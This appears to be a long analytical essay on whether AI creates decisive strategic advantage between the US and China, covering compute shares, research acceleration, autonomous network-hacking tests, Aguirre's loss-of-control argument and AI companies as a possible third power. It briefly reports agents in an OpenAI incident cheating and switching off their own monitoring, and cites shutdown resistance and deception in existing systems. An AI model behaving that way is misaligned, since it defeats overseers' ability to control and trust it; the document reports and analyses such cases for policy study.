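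The formula suggests that AI would produce some kinds of power much sooner than others. Nearly all the work of breaking into a computer network happens on computers, so $s$ is close to one. Building a navy requires steel, shipyards and years of construction, so $s$ is much lower. A state with 500 million extra thinkers could surpass every rival at hacking before it launched one additional ship.

The formula treats $s$ as fixed, but people reorganise their work to avoid bottlenecks. A laboratory might run simulations instead of slow experiments, or buy robots for the experiments it can't avoid, and AI would help with both. The formula is therefore more useful for predicting the first year or two of powerful AI than the first twenty years.

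### Decisive strategic advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The argument that AI could provide one depends on a feedback loop in which the leader uses its models to build better models, pulls further ahead, and eventually has weapons and strategy that nobody else can match. Amodei calls this a runaway advantage, and he compares a conflict between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice. He says defences exist in principle but would require comparably powerful AI.

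Amodei isn't sure that nuclear weapons, the obvious protection for the weaker side, would work. Powerful AI might find hidden submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. A takeover might instead proceed through surveillance and propaganda, with no point at which a nuclear response would make sense. He presents these as possibilities and accepts that deterrence may still hold.

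Whether a rival also gets the acceleration from the loop matters far more than the size of the leader's original lead. Suppose the leader is three months ahead when AI doubles the pace of its progress, while the rival continues at the old pace. Over the next year, the leader makes what would have been 24 months of progress at the old pace and the rival makes 12, so the gap grows from three months to fifteen. If the rival's pace doubles too, the gap stays at three months of progress at the old pace, which the rival can now cover in six weeks.

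In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society, Graylin argues that the AI race has no finish line because progress is continuous and competitors copy whatever works. Graylin also notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) likewise objects to the US government's picture of a contest with one finish line and one winner, since the United States and China are taking different paths. The nuclear comparison is a good reason to doubt that secrets will last long. But the worry is that AI might design better AI, which would make a four-year monopoly on it potentially much more important than the nuclear one was.

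Rivals could also act to stop a country from gaining a lasting lead. *Panda vs. Eagle* (Brakel, 2024), a reply to Aschenbrenner published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, predicts that China and Russia would probably take military action before the United States could achieve lasting dominance. In August 2026 CNAS, which favours competing hard, advised Washington to run an exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China got it first. Chinese analysts presumably think about an American lead in much the same way, which supports Brakel's prediction.

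### Five mechanisms, and how conversion fails

Jacob Stokes wrote the CNAS report *Superpowers and AGI*, according to CNAS's *Sharper* (2026). He assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and argues that a state must apply it to gain anything from it. The system must be able to carry out specific valuable tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. Stokes identifies five mechanisms for converting capability into power, each with limits, and says the conversion could sometimes prove unworkable.

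Economic growth is the most straightforward way for AI capability to become power. Amodei has suggested that powerful AI could raise growth to between 10% and 20% a year. An economy growing at 15% quadruples in ten years, while one growing at 3% gets about a third larger, so if the two started equal, one would end the decade three times the size of the other. Mowshowitz reasons in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most kinds of labour, economic power will depend mainly on how much AI a country can run, much as it now depends on labour. Amdahl's law, by which the steps AI doesn't speed up limit the overall gain, is a reason to expect slower growth, at least at first. The time adoption takes is another, and the country with the best model may not lead in adoption. Graylin notes that China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and that Chinese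 companies are deploying "good enough" AI on a huge scale. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that this is deliberate, because Chinese policymakers want a useful general-purpose technology more than they want AGI.

AI could also become power by influencing the world's information. Amodei's example is an AI agent that gets to know someone over years and gradually shapes all their opinions. China does well if influence is measured by how widely models have spread. Graylin says users have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and built over 180,000 other models from them. But a download gives the developer limited influence because, as Graylin also points out, people can run these models on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do.

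When people talk about a decisive advantage, most have new military capabilities in mind, and these take a long time to go from invention to use. Graylin says that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for national security work, and cites reports that it planned recent operations in Iran with a model that was 20 months old. A technical lead of a few months would be gone before the military could use it. A government that believed it had found a decisive weapon might skip certification, but the outcome of the war would then depend on an untested system, and Graylin expects the other side's response to be devastating even if the attack succeeded.

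Large-scale misalignment or loss of control would make AI capability a source of weakness. RAND makes the related argument that AI's value to a country is what remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and wider disruption. It divides the AI race into five races: to develop AGI, gain military power, adopt AI across the economy, dominate the global AI ecosystem and manage large-scale risk. A country could win the race to AGI and then lose its gains by failing to manage large-scale risk.

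Finally, AI could change a country's politics. Amodei predicted in 2025 that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. If he is right, the country leading in AI may also suffer the most upheaval. Graylin cites World Bank data showing that more than 60% of the American workforce is exposed to AI, compared with about 40% in China. Stokes recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society and treats them as part of the competition.

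He also expects the competition to pass through four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. The phases may blur if AGI arrives gradually or outsiders cannot observe it. That would make the finish line less clear, but the world would not necessarily be safer, because each government might fear that the other had already secretly crossed some threshold.

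Graylin's case against a winner-take-all race fits with much of this. The best model in one popular coding tool changed nearly every month in 2025, and Chinese models released early in 2026 came within a few per cent of the American ones at about a tenth of the price. When good models are cheap, the advantage goes to whoever uses them best. Graylin adds that the loudest believers in decisive advantage are AI companies and their investors, who profit from lighter regulation and more government funding. This is strong evidence against the view that a small lead in today's models brings dominance, but weaker evidence against the feedback loop, because it mostly comes from a period when AI was doing much less of the research.

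### How concentrated AI is

A paper from OpenAI on AI and international security identifies the features of AI that would matter most in relations between states. They include resource dependencies, which determine who can keep up, and the ways capabilities spread, which determine how fast an advantage erodes. The United States and China are far apart on resource dependencies but much closer on the spread of capabilities than that gap would suggest.

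The United States has acquired 72% of the AI computing power added worldwide since 2022, and 78% of that added in the first half of 2026. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, takes these figures from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. China has about 10% of the world's computing power but 18% of the chips, so its average chip is a little over half as powerful as the world average. 何 attributes the difference to weaker chip models and export controls. Epoch relies heavily on customs records, which it can do because nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, a late stage of manufacture.

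The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller. Graylin says estimates once put it at 12 to 14 months, but by spring 2026 it had narrowed to two or three months. That may be a little generous to China. Some of the supporting evidence concerns popularity, where low prices help Chinese models a lot, and American companies have at times held back their strongest models, so outsiders couldn't include them in comparisons. Still, even a six-month gap would be surprisingly small given a seven-to-one difference in computing power.

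Training one excellent model takes a fraction of a country's chips, and a follower can learn from published research or from the leader's products. But every copy of the model needs chips to run, so China may be close to the United States in the quality of each artificial worker and far behind in how many it can run. CNAS accuses Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models without authorisation. Graylin thinks this explains little of China's progress, since researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers.

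All of these quantities are growing quickly. Emberson, at Epoch, estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3× a year since 2022. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, by Josh You, finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, about 2.5× a year since 2024. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* measures how much work AI agents can do on the available chips, which is closer to the country's population. That grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6×. At 4.6× a year, a rate Epoch expects to slow, the number of artificial workers would multiply by about 21 in two years without any improvement in the model.

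If China's share of computing power stayed constant, it would have as much as the United States has now in roughly two years, because 7.2-fold growth takes about 20 months at Emberson's rate and 26 at You's. The United States would still have about seven times as much as China by then. The effect of this lag depends on where power comes from. If it comes from crossing a threshold, such as being able to design a dangerous pathogen or disable a power grid, China would cross it about two years after the United States, and the American advantage would end. If it comes from relative size, as in economic output or a contest between attacking and defending AI agents, reaching today's American level would not help China.

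### Research speed and hacking skill in late 2026

Until recently, the feedback loop behind decisive advantage was mostly a theory. The best evidence that it has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent AI evaluator, had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

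METR concluded that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of a general capability index, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. This could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

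If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, then on a simple reading it has made research about 1.8 times as fast. Under the bottleneck formula, that speed-up is consistent with two cases. AI could be doing 44% of the work almost instantly while the people doing the rest set the pace, in which case the speed-up is near its ceiling. Or AI could be doing 90% of the work about twice as fast as people did, in which case research could still become about five times faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points to METR's finding of no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That favours the second interpretation, and he thinks a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away.

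Outsiders can't check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It did so to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Given these redactions, Anthropic evidently believes that knowing how to automate research is an advantage it can keep for a while. In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

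One would expect AI capability to become power first through hacking, and the latest test results fit that expectation. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder networks, the hardest of which, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run without human help, whereas the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

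The test was easier for the models in some ways. The institute had switched off their safeguards, the simulated company had no security team watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. An attacker using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra against a well-defended target would do worse. A government that could obtain the model without safeguards would have to overcome only the target's defenses, and at $50 an attempt it could afford to try many targets.

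These results support both sides of the argument about decisive advantage. In eight months, the best models went from beating a weak network to beating a hardened one, a jump that could catch a rival unprepared. But the leader changed in that time, from Anthropic to OpenAI. Graylin had already noted in the spring that a publicly available OpenAI model matched Mythos at hacking, and concluded that any advantage in software is temporary. So far, the evidence suggests that large leads appear often and don't last long. The main reason to expect that to change would be a sustained research loop that only one country had.

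### Who directs an obedient AI

If AI does what it is told, its power belongs to whoever gives the instructions. Amodei ranks the possible holders by how much they worry him. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because it combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. Democracies competitive in AI come next, followed by undemocratic countries that host large data centres and could seize them. AI companies are last, mainly because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure.

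Power could also become more concentrated within a state. Autocrats have always needed soldiers and police, who might refuse an order. Amodei fears that a handful of people could run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. On this view, AI could change who controls the United States and China, but it would not itself be a third superpower.

Amodei's ranking assumes that somebody holds the power, but Anthony Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (2025), a Future of Life Institute paper, argues that nobody would hold the power that comes with superintelligence.

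### Aguirre's argument that AI would absorb power

Aguirre defines meaningful human control as people's ability to understand what a system is doing, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people would lose all of these abilities with superintelligent agents, by the following steps.

1. Speed. Aguirre imagines a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth of the rate of a fast-growing company. A year at the company lasts about a week for this executive. By the time they have read a report, the company has moved on.
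2. Complexity. The company's decisions also become too intricate for the executive to follow. They can still approve plans, but they depend on summaries written by the staff they are supposed to supervise.
3. Delegation. Competitors are in the same position, and any company that waits for its executive falls behind. Commercial and military pressure therefore pushes everyone to hand over more decisions.
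4. Conflict. If the system's goals differ from its owners', controlling it becomes a contest against an opponent that is faster and better at strategy. Aguirre thinks people would lose that contest whatever restrictions they began with.

Tools give power to the people who hold them, but Aguirre concludes that AI will "more and more absorb power" as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. A race to superintelligence would then be self-defeating, because winning would only determine who lets an uncontrollable power into the world. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 435*, interprets this as a warning about accidental disempowerment, in which people might survive but find that they had given up control of their future.

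This is the most direct route from the instrument reading to the actor reading, and delegation is its best-supported step. Amodei says that some of the strongest engineers he knows now hand over almost all their coding to AI. The bottleneck formula shows why the pressure to continue would be so strong. If AI does 90% of an organisation's work 100 times as fast, and people keep the other 10% so that they can check it, the organisation runs about nine times as fast as before. A competitor that keeps only 1% for people runs about 50 times as fast. Because human oversight is the slow part of the work, an organisation gives up more speed by keeping it as the AI gets better. Some institutions still resist this pressure. The American military, for example, accepts the long delay of a year-long certification process in order to keep control.

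The argument from speed is partly established. Models already work faster than their supervisors, and in the July incident at OpenAI the agents found a way to cheat within four hours. But a fiftyfold difference across a whole organisation is a forecast. The argument from complexity is more speculative. Investigators could largely reconstruct what the July agents had done by reading their messages and written reasoning, which suggests that today's systems can be understood, at least after the fact, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence could be.

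As evidence of conflict, Aguirre cites power-seeking, strategic deception and resistance to shutdown in existing systems. These behaviours are real, but none of the recent incidents establishes that a system had a lasting aim. Aguirre replies that conflict isn't essential, because even a perfectly loyal system would think so much faster and more deeply than humans that their control of it would be impossible or meaningless. His argument therefore rests mostly on claims about speed and complexity, which are forecasts.

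He also predicts that AI will advance from AGI to superintelligence faster than most people assume. METR's doubling is consistent with this, but it concerns one company over one year. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2023) described the AI systems of the time as either capable but narrow, general but in need of constant supervision, or autonomous but limited in scope. Agents in 2026 can work for days on varied tasks, so these categories have started to merge, which is evidence for his forecasts.

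Aguirre thinks a controlled superintelligence might be achievable through formally verified systems (those mathematically proven to behave as specified) that gain abilities slowly and with extreme care. He doubts anyone will do this without a near-complete reversal of current practice. His conclusion is therefore a prediction about competing companies and governments as much as about AI, and an agreement between the United States and China could in principle make it false.

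### Chips, electricity and law

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* sets out similar reasoning and records the common-sense reply that people already own software far superior to them at particular decisions and don't seem to lose power as a result. A navigation app picks a better route than the driver could, but the driver still chooses the destination. This is a good reply to the claim that superior competence alone transfers power, but it is less convincing for agents that would set budgets, hire contractors and advise on strategy, because that work gradually determines people's goals as well as how they reach them.

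A more substantial reply is that owners control what AI needs. A data centre is a large building connected to the power grid, and its operator can turn it off. Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI, and their supply chain, which runs through Taiwan, is easy to find and hard to replace. The law also recognises people, companies and states as owners, and a court can order a firm to stop operating a model. OpenAI used its control as an owner when it quarantined its model in July. To become independent, an AI system would need to obtain chips and electricity without its owners' help, or find people willing to supply them.

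On present evidence, this reply is correct. Today's AI systems depend completely on infrastructure that people own and guard, and any power these systems generate belongs to companies and governments. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would start in the same position, because all of its members would run on computers that people own.

But owning the switch guarantees only the last of Aguirre's five kinds of control, emergency shutdown, and an owner has to be willing to use it. Mowshowitz argues that people who nominally have control, but can't exercise it in practice, have already lost it. Shutting AI down becomes more disruptive as hospitals, banks and armies come to rely on it, while the evidence that something is wrong may remain ambiguous, as it was for the agents that switched off their own monitoring. Rivalry makes the decision harder, because if the United States turned off its most capable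 systems on a suspicion and China left its own running, the United States would have given up 500 million workers. Each government would find it much easier to shut down its systems if it were confident that the other would too.

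## AI companies as the third power

If the power that AI creates belongs to whoever owns the systems, AI companies are the obvious candidates for a third power. They do well on the tests that AI agents struggle with. A company has lasting aims, plans around what rivals and regulators will do, and owns money and computing power. It can also sign a contract and stick to it, because its board can overrule everyone else in the firm. Its independence is doubtful, however, because every frontier laboratory operates under some state's laws. A laboratory's claim to be a power therefore depends on how much that state can make it do.

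### Bremmer's technopolar world

In *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?*, Bremmer traces the present order to the 1648 Peace of Westphalia, which made control of territory the basis of international relations. Since then, states have made war and peace, enforced laws and controlled the movement of goods, people and information. He thinks the internet could end that arrangement.

Bremmer's main evidence in 2021 was that Facebook and Twitter suspended a sitting president's accounts after the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. He concluded that the big American platforms had taken over parts of society, the economy and national security that only states used to control. He said the same of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent in China.

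GZERO Media's *The next great game* divides this sovereignty over digital space into three parts. Companies define the space and its boundaries, write the algorithms that determine what happens inside it, and set the terms for taking part. These powers roughly correspond to a state's control over its borders, laws and citizenship. However, people can use several platforms at once and leave any of them, which is much harder to do with countries.

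Bremmer expected companies to follow one of three strategies. "Globalists" try to reach customers and influence politics everywhere. "National champions" align themselves with a government and its goals. "Techno-utopians" expect technology to outgrow politics and perhaps make governments obsolete.

He has since revised this picture considerably. In GZERO Media's *Why governments vs big tech is the wrong question*, he writes that the retreat from open markets has hurt globalists such as Apple and Tesla, while national champions such as Microsoft and Palantir thrive on their ties to Washington. He adds that some of the techno-utopians, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, have turned to taking over the American state. In a later essay, which the newsletter TEW List reposted, he argues that the companies' sovereignty extends beyond digital space to parts of the physical world.

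The revision makes the companies look stronger but weakens the case for counting them as a separate power, because two of the three strategies now depend on a government. A company that captures the American state may well be more powerful than one that ignores it, but the result is the same superpower with different people in charge. Bremmer is also more cautious than the word "technopolar" suggests. GZERO Media's *What is a technopolar world?* describes a world that is not fully technopolar, with companies dominant mainly in the virtual realm.

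### Why AI laboratories might be different

Bremmer's original thesis was about platforms, whose power came from their users, whereas frontier laboratories own something that governments want for themselves. Segal argues that these laboratories are geopolitical actors largely because they hold most of the knowledge of how to build new models and what those models can do, so a breakthrough could take a government by surprise. He adds that the companies could set technical and safety standards before governments do, which would limit what governments could later require.

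Segal also bases his case on money, comparing the roughly $3.3 billion that Washington invested in non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025 with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The private figure is about 33 times as large, but the comparison overstates the companies' advantage because it leaves out military research and compares a research budget with a broader kind of spending.

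OpenAI acknowledges some of this. In *Our principles*, it calls itself "a much larger force in the world" than it used to be and expects periods when it will have to work with governments and international agencies before going further. Euronews (2026) quotes the company warning of a future in which "a small handful of companies" control superintelligence.

Friedman's proposal that Washington and Beijing work with seven AI companies follows from Segal's point about knowledge. If only the laboratories know what their models can do, an agreement made without them might regulate the wrong thing. But needing a company's help doesn't make it a party to the agreement. DuPont was the largest maker of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and its work on substitutes helped the 1987 Montreal Protocol succeed, but states negotiated and signed the treaty. Friedman seems to see the roles similarly.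 Friedman's September 2026 column, *Controlar la IA es ahora más importante que la rivalidad*, puts the duty to cooperate on Trump and Xi.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public, citing a leap in the model's hacking ability. Instead, through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations it chose, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their software. A private company was therefore deciding who could defend themselves with one of the most capable hacking tools in the world, a decision similar to those governments make when they license arms exports.

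Outsiders could judge the decision only partly, and only afterwards. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but no clear practical gain in finding them. OpenAI later made a similar choice. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to release its Astra model broadly but limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first.

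This is probably the best evidence for the view that AI companies are the third power, because Anthropic chose who got access. But a company can control access to a capability only until a competitor has it too, and a publicly available OpenAI model matched Mythos at hacking that same spring. In June, Anthropic itself released a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

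### The cryptography request

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a more serious case. Over the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google privately told the US government that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The companies had not broken encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China would steal the work.

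The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, then asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, The New York Times reported on December 3. The agency also asked them to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with it. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, says the agency made the request some weeks before the news came out. VandeHei says it is unclear whether all the laboratories complied.

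The two companies issued a joint statement on December 5 (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography (encryption designed to withstand quantum computers). The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. They are moving their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

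The two companies did not announce a pause. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries, which seems to be a polite refusal, or at least a public disagreement. If it was a refusal, they declined a request from the most powerful signals intelligence agency in the world and kept working with it.

The companies still gave the government a lot of what it wanted. In July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), Anthropic had published its attacks on two other cryptographic algorithms, including one that significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. It judged that neither attack affected any system in use. In December, with more at stake, it kept its methods secret. The NSA issued its public warning sooner than even the companies had expected.

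VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likens this to "a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't name the models or explain what legal power the government used, so this is weaker evidence than the joint statement. But if he is right, American laboratories are much less independent than the Mythos decision made them look, because the government can already stop a release without telling the public.

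### The proposals to limit capability

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on shared limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Under the proposal, the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a laboratory must show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

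OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads $N$ pieces of text in order and gives probability $p_i$ to the piece that actually comes next at step $i$. Its loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

and its perplexity is $e^L$. A model that always gives the right answer a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower scores. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had published the company's scores a week earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes his admission that this gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

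Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published the company's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to using loss as a limit. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses much of what makes the model capable. Kaplan also thinks loss is easy to game, and that capping it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

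That last objection is serious because a cap on perplexity could encourage reinforcement learning, the kind of training that seems most likely to give a model unintended aims. Højmark and colleagues found that a model sided with its grader more as reinforcement learning went on. A less serious problem is that perplexity depends on how a model splits up text, so the companies would need a common unit to compare scores.

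So far this resembles arms control between states. Rivals disclose sensitive figures, propose ceilings and argue about how to count. Altman had also addressed the UN Security Council in September. But OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

Dario Amodei wants the state to regulate AI companies. On the same day as OpenAI's proposal, he suggested that Congress consider independent audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company can use a new model to develop the next one. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes his reason: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." He also wants the government to have the authority to block training or releases.

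In Waltz's theory, states have to look after themselves because there is no authority above them. American AI laboratories are under the authority of the US government, and at least one of them is asking it to do more, which is strong evidence that they are not sovereign. The laboratories know that the government could impose rules on all of them, which they can't do to each other.

A sceptic would say that asking for rules is itself a way to exercise power. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than start-ups can. The companies' interest in such rules should make people wary of any they draft, but it doesn't show that they can get the laws they want. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the heads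 of the four biggest laboratories endorsed slower development in September, all within nine hours. By early December they had signed a voluntary accord at the White House, but there were still no new laws.

*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) says that most people agree the AI industry needs oversight but few trust the industry itself. The companies also want different things. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and found a variety of proposals without clear rules. The companies can act individually but not as a bloc, so treating them as the third power gives at most several new powers, each much smaller than the United States or China.

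### What Washington can do to a company

Jurisdiction is a government's most basic form of leverage over an AI company. The company's staff, bank accounts and many of its data centres are in a country whose courts can fine it or order it to stop. The East India Company is probably the closest precedent for a company as a great power. Unlike any AI company, it had an army, which numbered about 260,000 men in the early nineteenth century, but Parliament still took away its rule over India in 1858.

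The government is also a large customer. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In Bremmer's framing, they disagreed about whether a company's terms and conditions apply to an army. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which Segal says was apparently meant to punish the company and intimidate others. On February 28, OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon.

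The Pentagon could do this because it had another supplier, which it would not have if one laboratory were far ahead. Even with that alternative, the government could not easily do without Claude, which Segal notes was supporting American military operations in Iran at the time of the designation. The government could take away contracts and damage Anthropic's reputation, but the company could live without its approval. Some users boycotted ChatGPT in favour of Claude, and by late April investors valued Anthropic at $800 billion, according to Euronews.

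Export controls let a government decide which foreigners a company may sell to. Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* lists infrastructure partnerships, bans on foreign platforms and controls on advanced chips as state responses to the power of private firms. It also says that a handful of companies operate beyond the reach of domestic regulation, which seems inconsistent with those measures. More plausibly, governments can control where AI companies sell and what they buy much more easily than what they build. The NSA's reported reviews matter because they involve the government in development itself.

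A mutual promise by AI companies to hold back better products might violate the Sherman Act of 1890, the antitrust law that forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. As Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan, each laboratory would adopt the common limits individually, which would be easier to defend in court than a joint agreement. The government can still tolerate, exempt or prosecute such an arrangement, so even the companies' attempts at self-restraint depend partly on Washington.

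### Why China is different

Beijing's hold over its companies is tighter and less dependent on courts. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. It would have been the largest listing in history, and Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised the regulators in public. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion, for abusing its market position. Both events came before Bremmer's essay on the technopolar moment, so his inclusion of Alibaba looked doubtful even then.

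The Communist Party also has organisations inside large private companies. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work, and since 2023 providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment before offering it to the Chinese public. Segal describes a comprehensive plan of military-civil fusion, which speeds up the transfer of technologies such as AI to the Chinese military. A Chinese laboratory that disagreed with its government could lobby quietly or move slowly, but it is hard to imagine one publicly resisting the army over autonomous weapons and keeping its investors.

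Chinese companies are still not just departments of the state. They compete fiercely with each other, and officials depend on their engineers much as American officials depend on Anthropic's. But in the negotiations Friedman proposes, American companies could contradict Washington, while any Chinese companies would almost certainly follow Beijing's line. Chinese negotiators might also doubt that Anthropic or OpenAI was speaking for itself, especially after reports that the NSA reviews their models in secret.

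### What the company reading explains

Everything the companies and agencies did in these cases makes sense without assuming that AI systems want anything. Executives and officials made the decisions, for reasons that included safety, profit, reputation and fear of China. Treating the companies as the third power also explains why an agreement between governments could fail if the laboratories withheld what they knew. It is weaker at explaining events that nobody decided on, such as the break-in at the Australian Medicare portal, which it can treat only as negligence because no executive chose it.

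The companies doubt that their control will last. Altman and Brockman write that even a perfectly aligned AI may be "beyond our control" if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Such warnings also make the product sound impressive, so the companies' actions are better evidence of what they believe. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and Amodei says Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. Both accounts come from the companies, but they suggest that the people in charge take the possibility of losing control seriously.

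The main weakness of the argument that AI companies are the third power is that it gives Washington and Beijing little reason to unite. Each government can discipline its own companies without the other's help, and each benefits when its own companies are strong and the other's are not. The two governments would share an interest in opposing the companies only if both were losing control of them, and in 2026 Beijing showed little sign of losing control.

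## How a third player changes the strategy of the other two

AI companies give Washington and Beijing little reason to unite, so any common interest between the two governments must come from the AI systems themselves. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show how strong that interest must be to change what either government does. The simplest case is a race between only two states.

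### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Suppose each state can either race to build superintelligence or hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by racing, whatever the other does, but if both race, they end up worse off than if both had held back. Neither has much reason to trust the other's promise to hold back, because each gains by breaking its promise.

In a trust dilemma, both sides do best by holding back together, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to. It is also called the stag hunt, after Rousseau's parable in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, think competition over AI looks more like a stag hunt than a race. However, their "stag" consists of commercial gains and avoiding mistakes such as overestimating the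 other side's threat, so their case for cooperation doesn't depend on superintelligence.

The two dilemmas need different remedies. A prisoner's dilemma needs a penalty large enough that neither side gains by cheating. In a trust dilemma, each side will hold back if it has good evidence that the other is doing the same, since neither wants to race alone.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. For the sake of argument, they accept two assumptions that people who favour racing usually make: that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that states are rational, well informed and put their own survival first. They argue that these assumptions imply a race would be self-defeating, because it would create three dangers.

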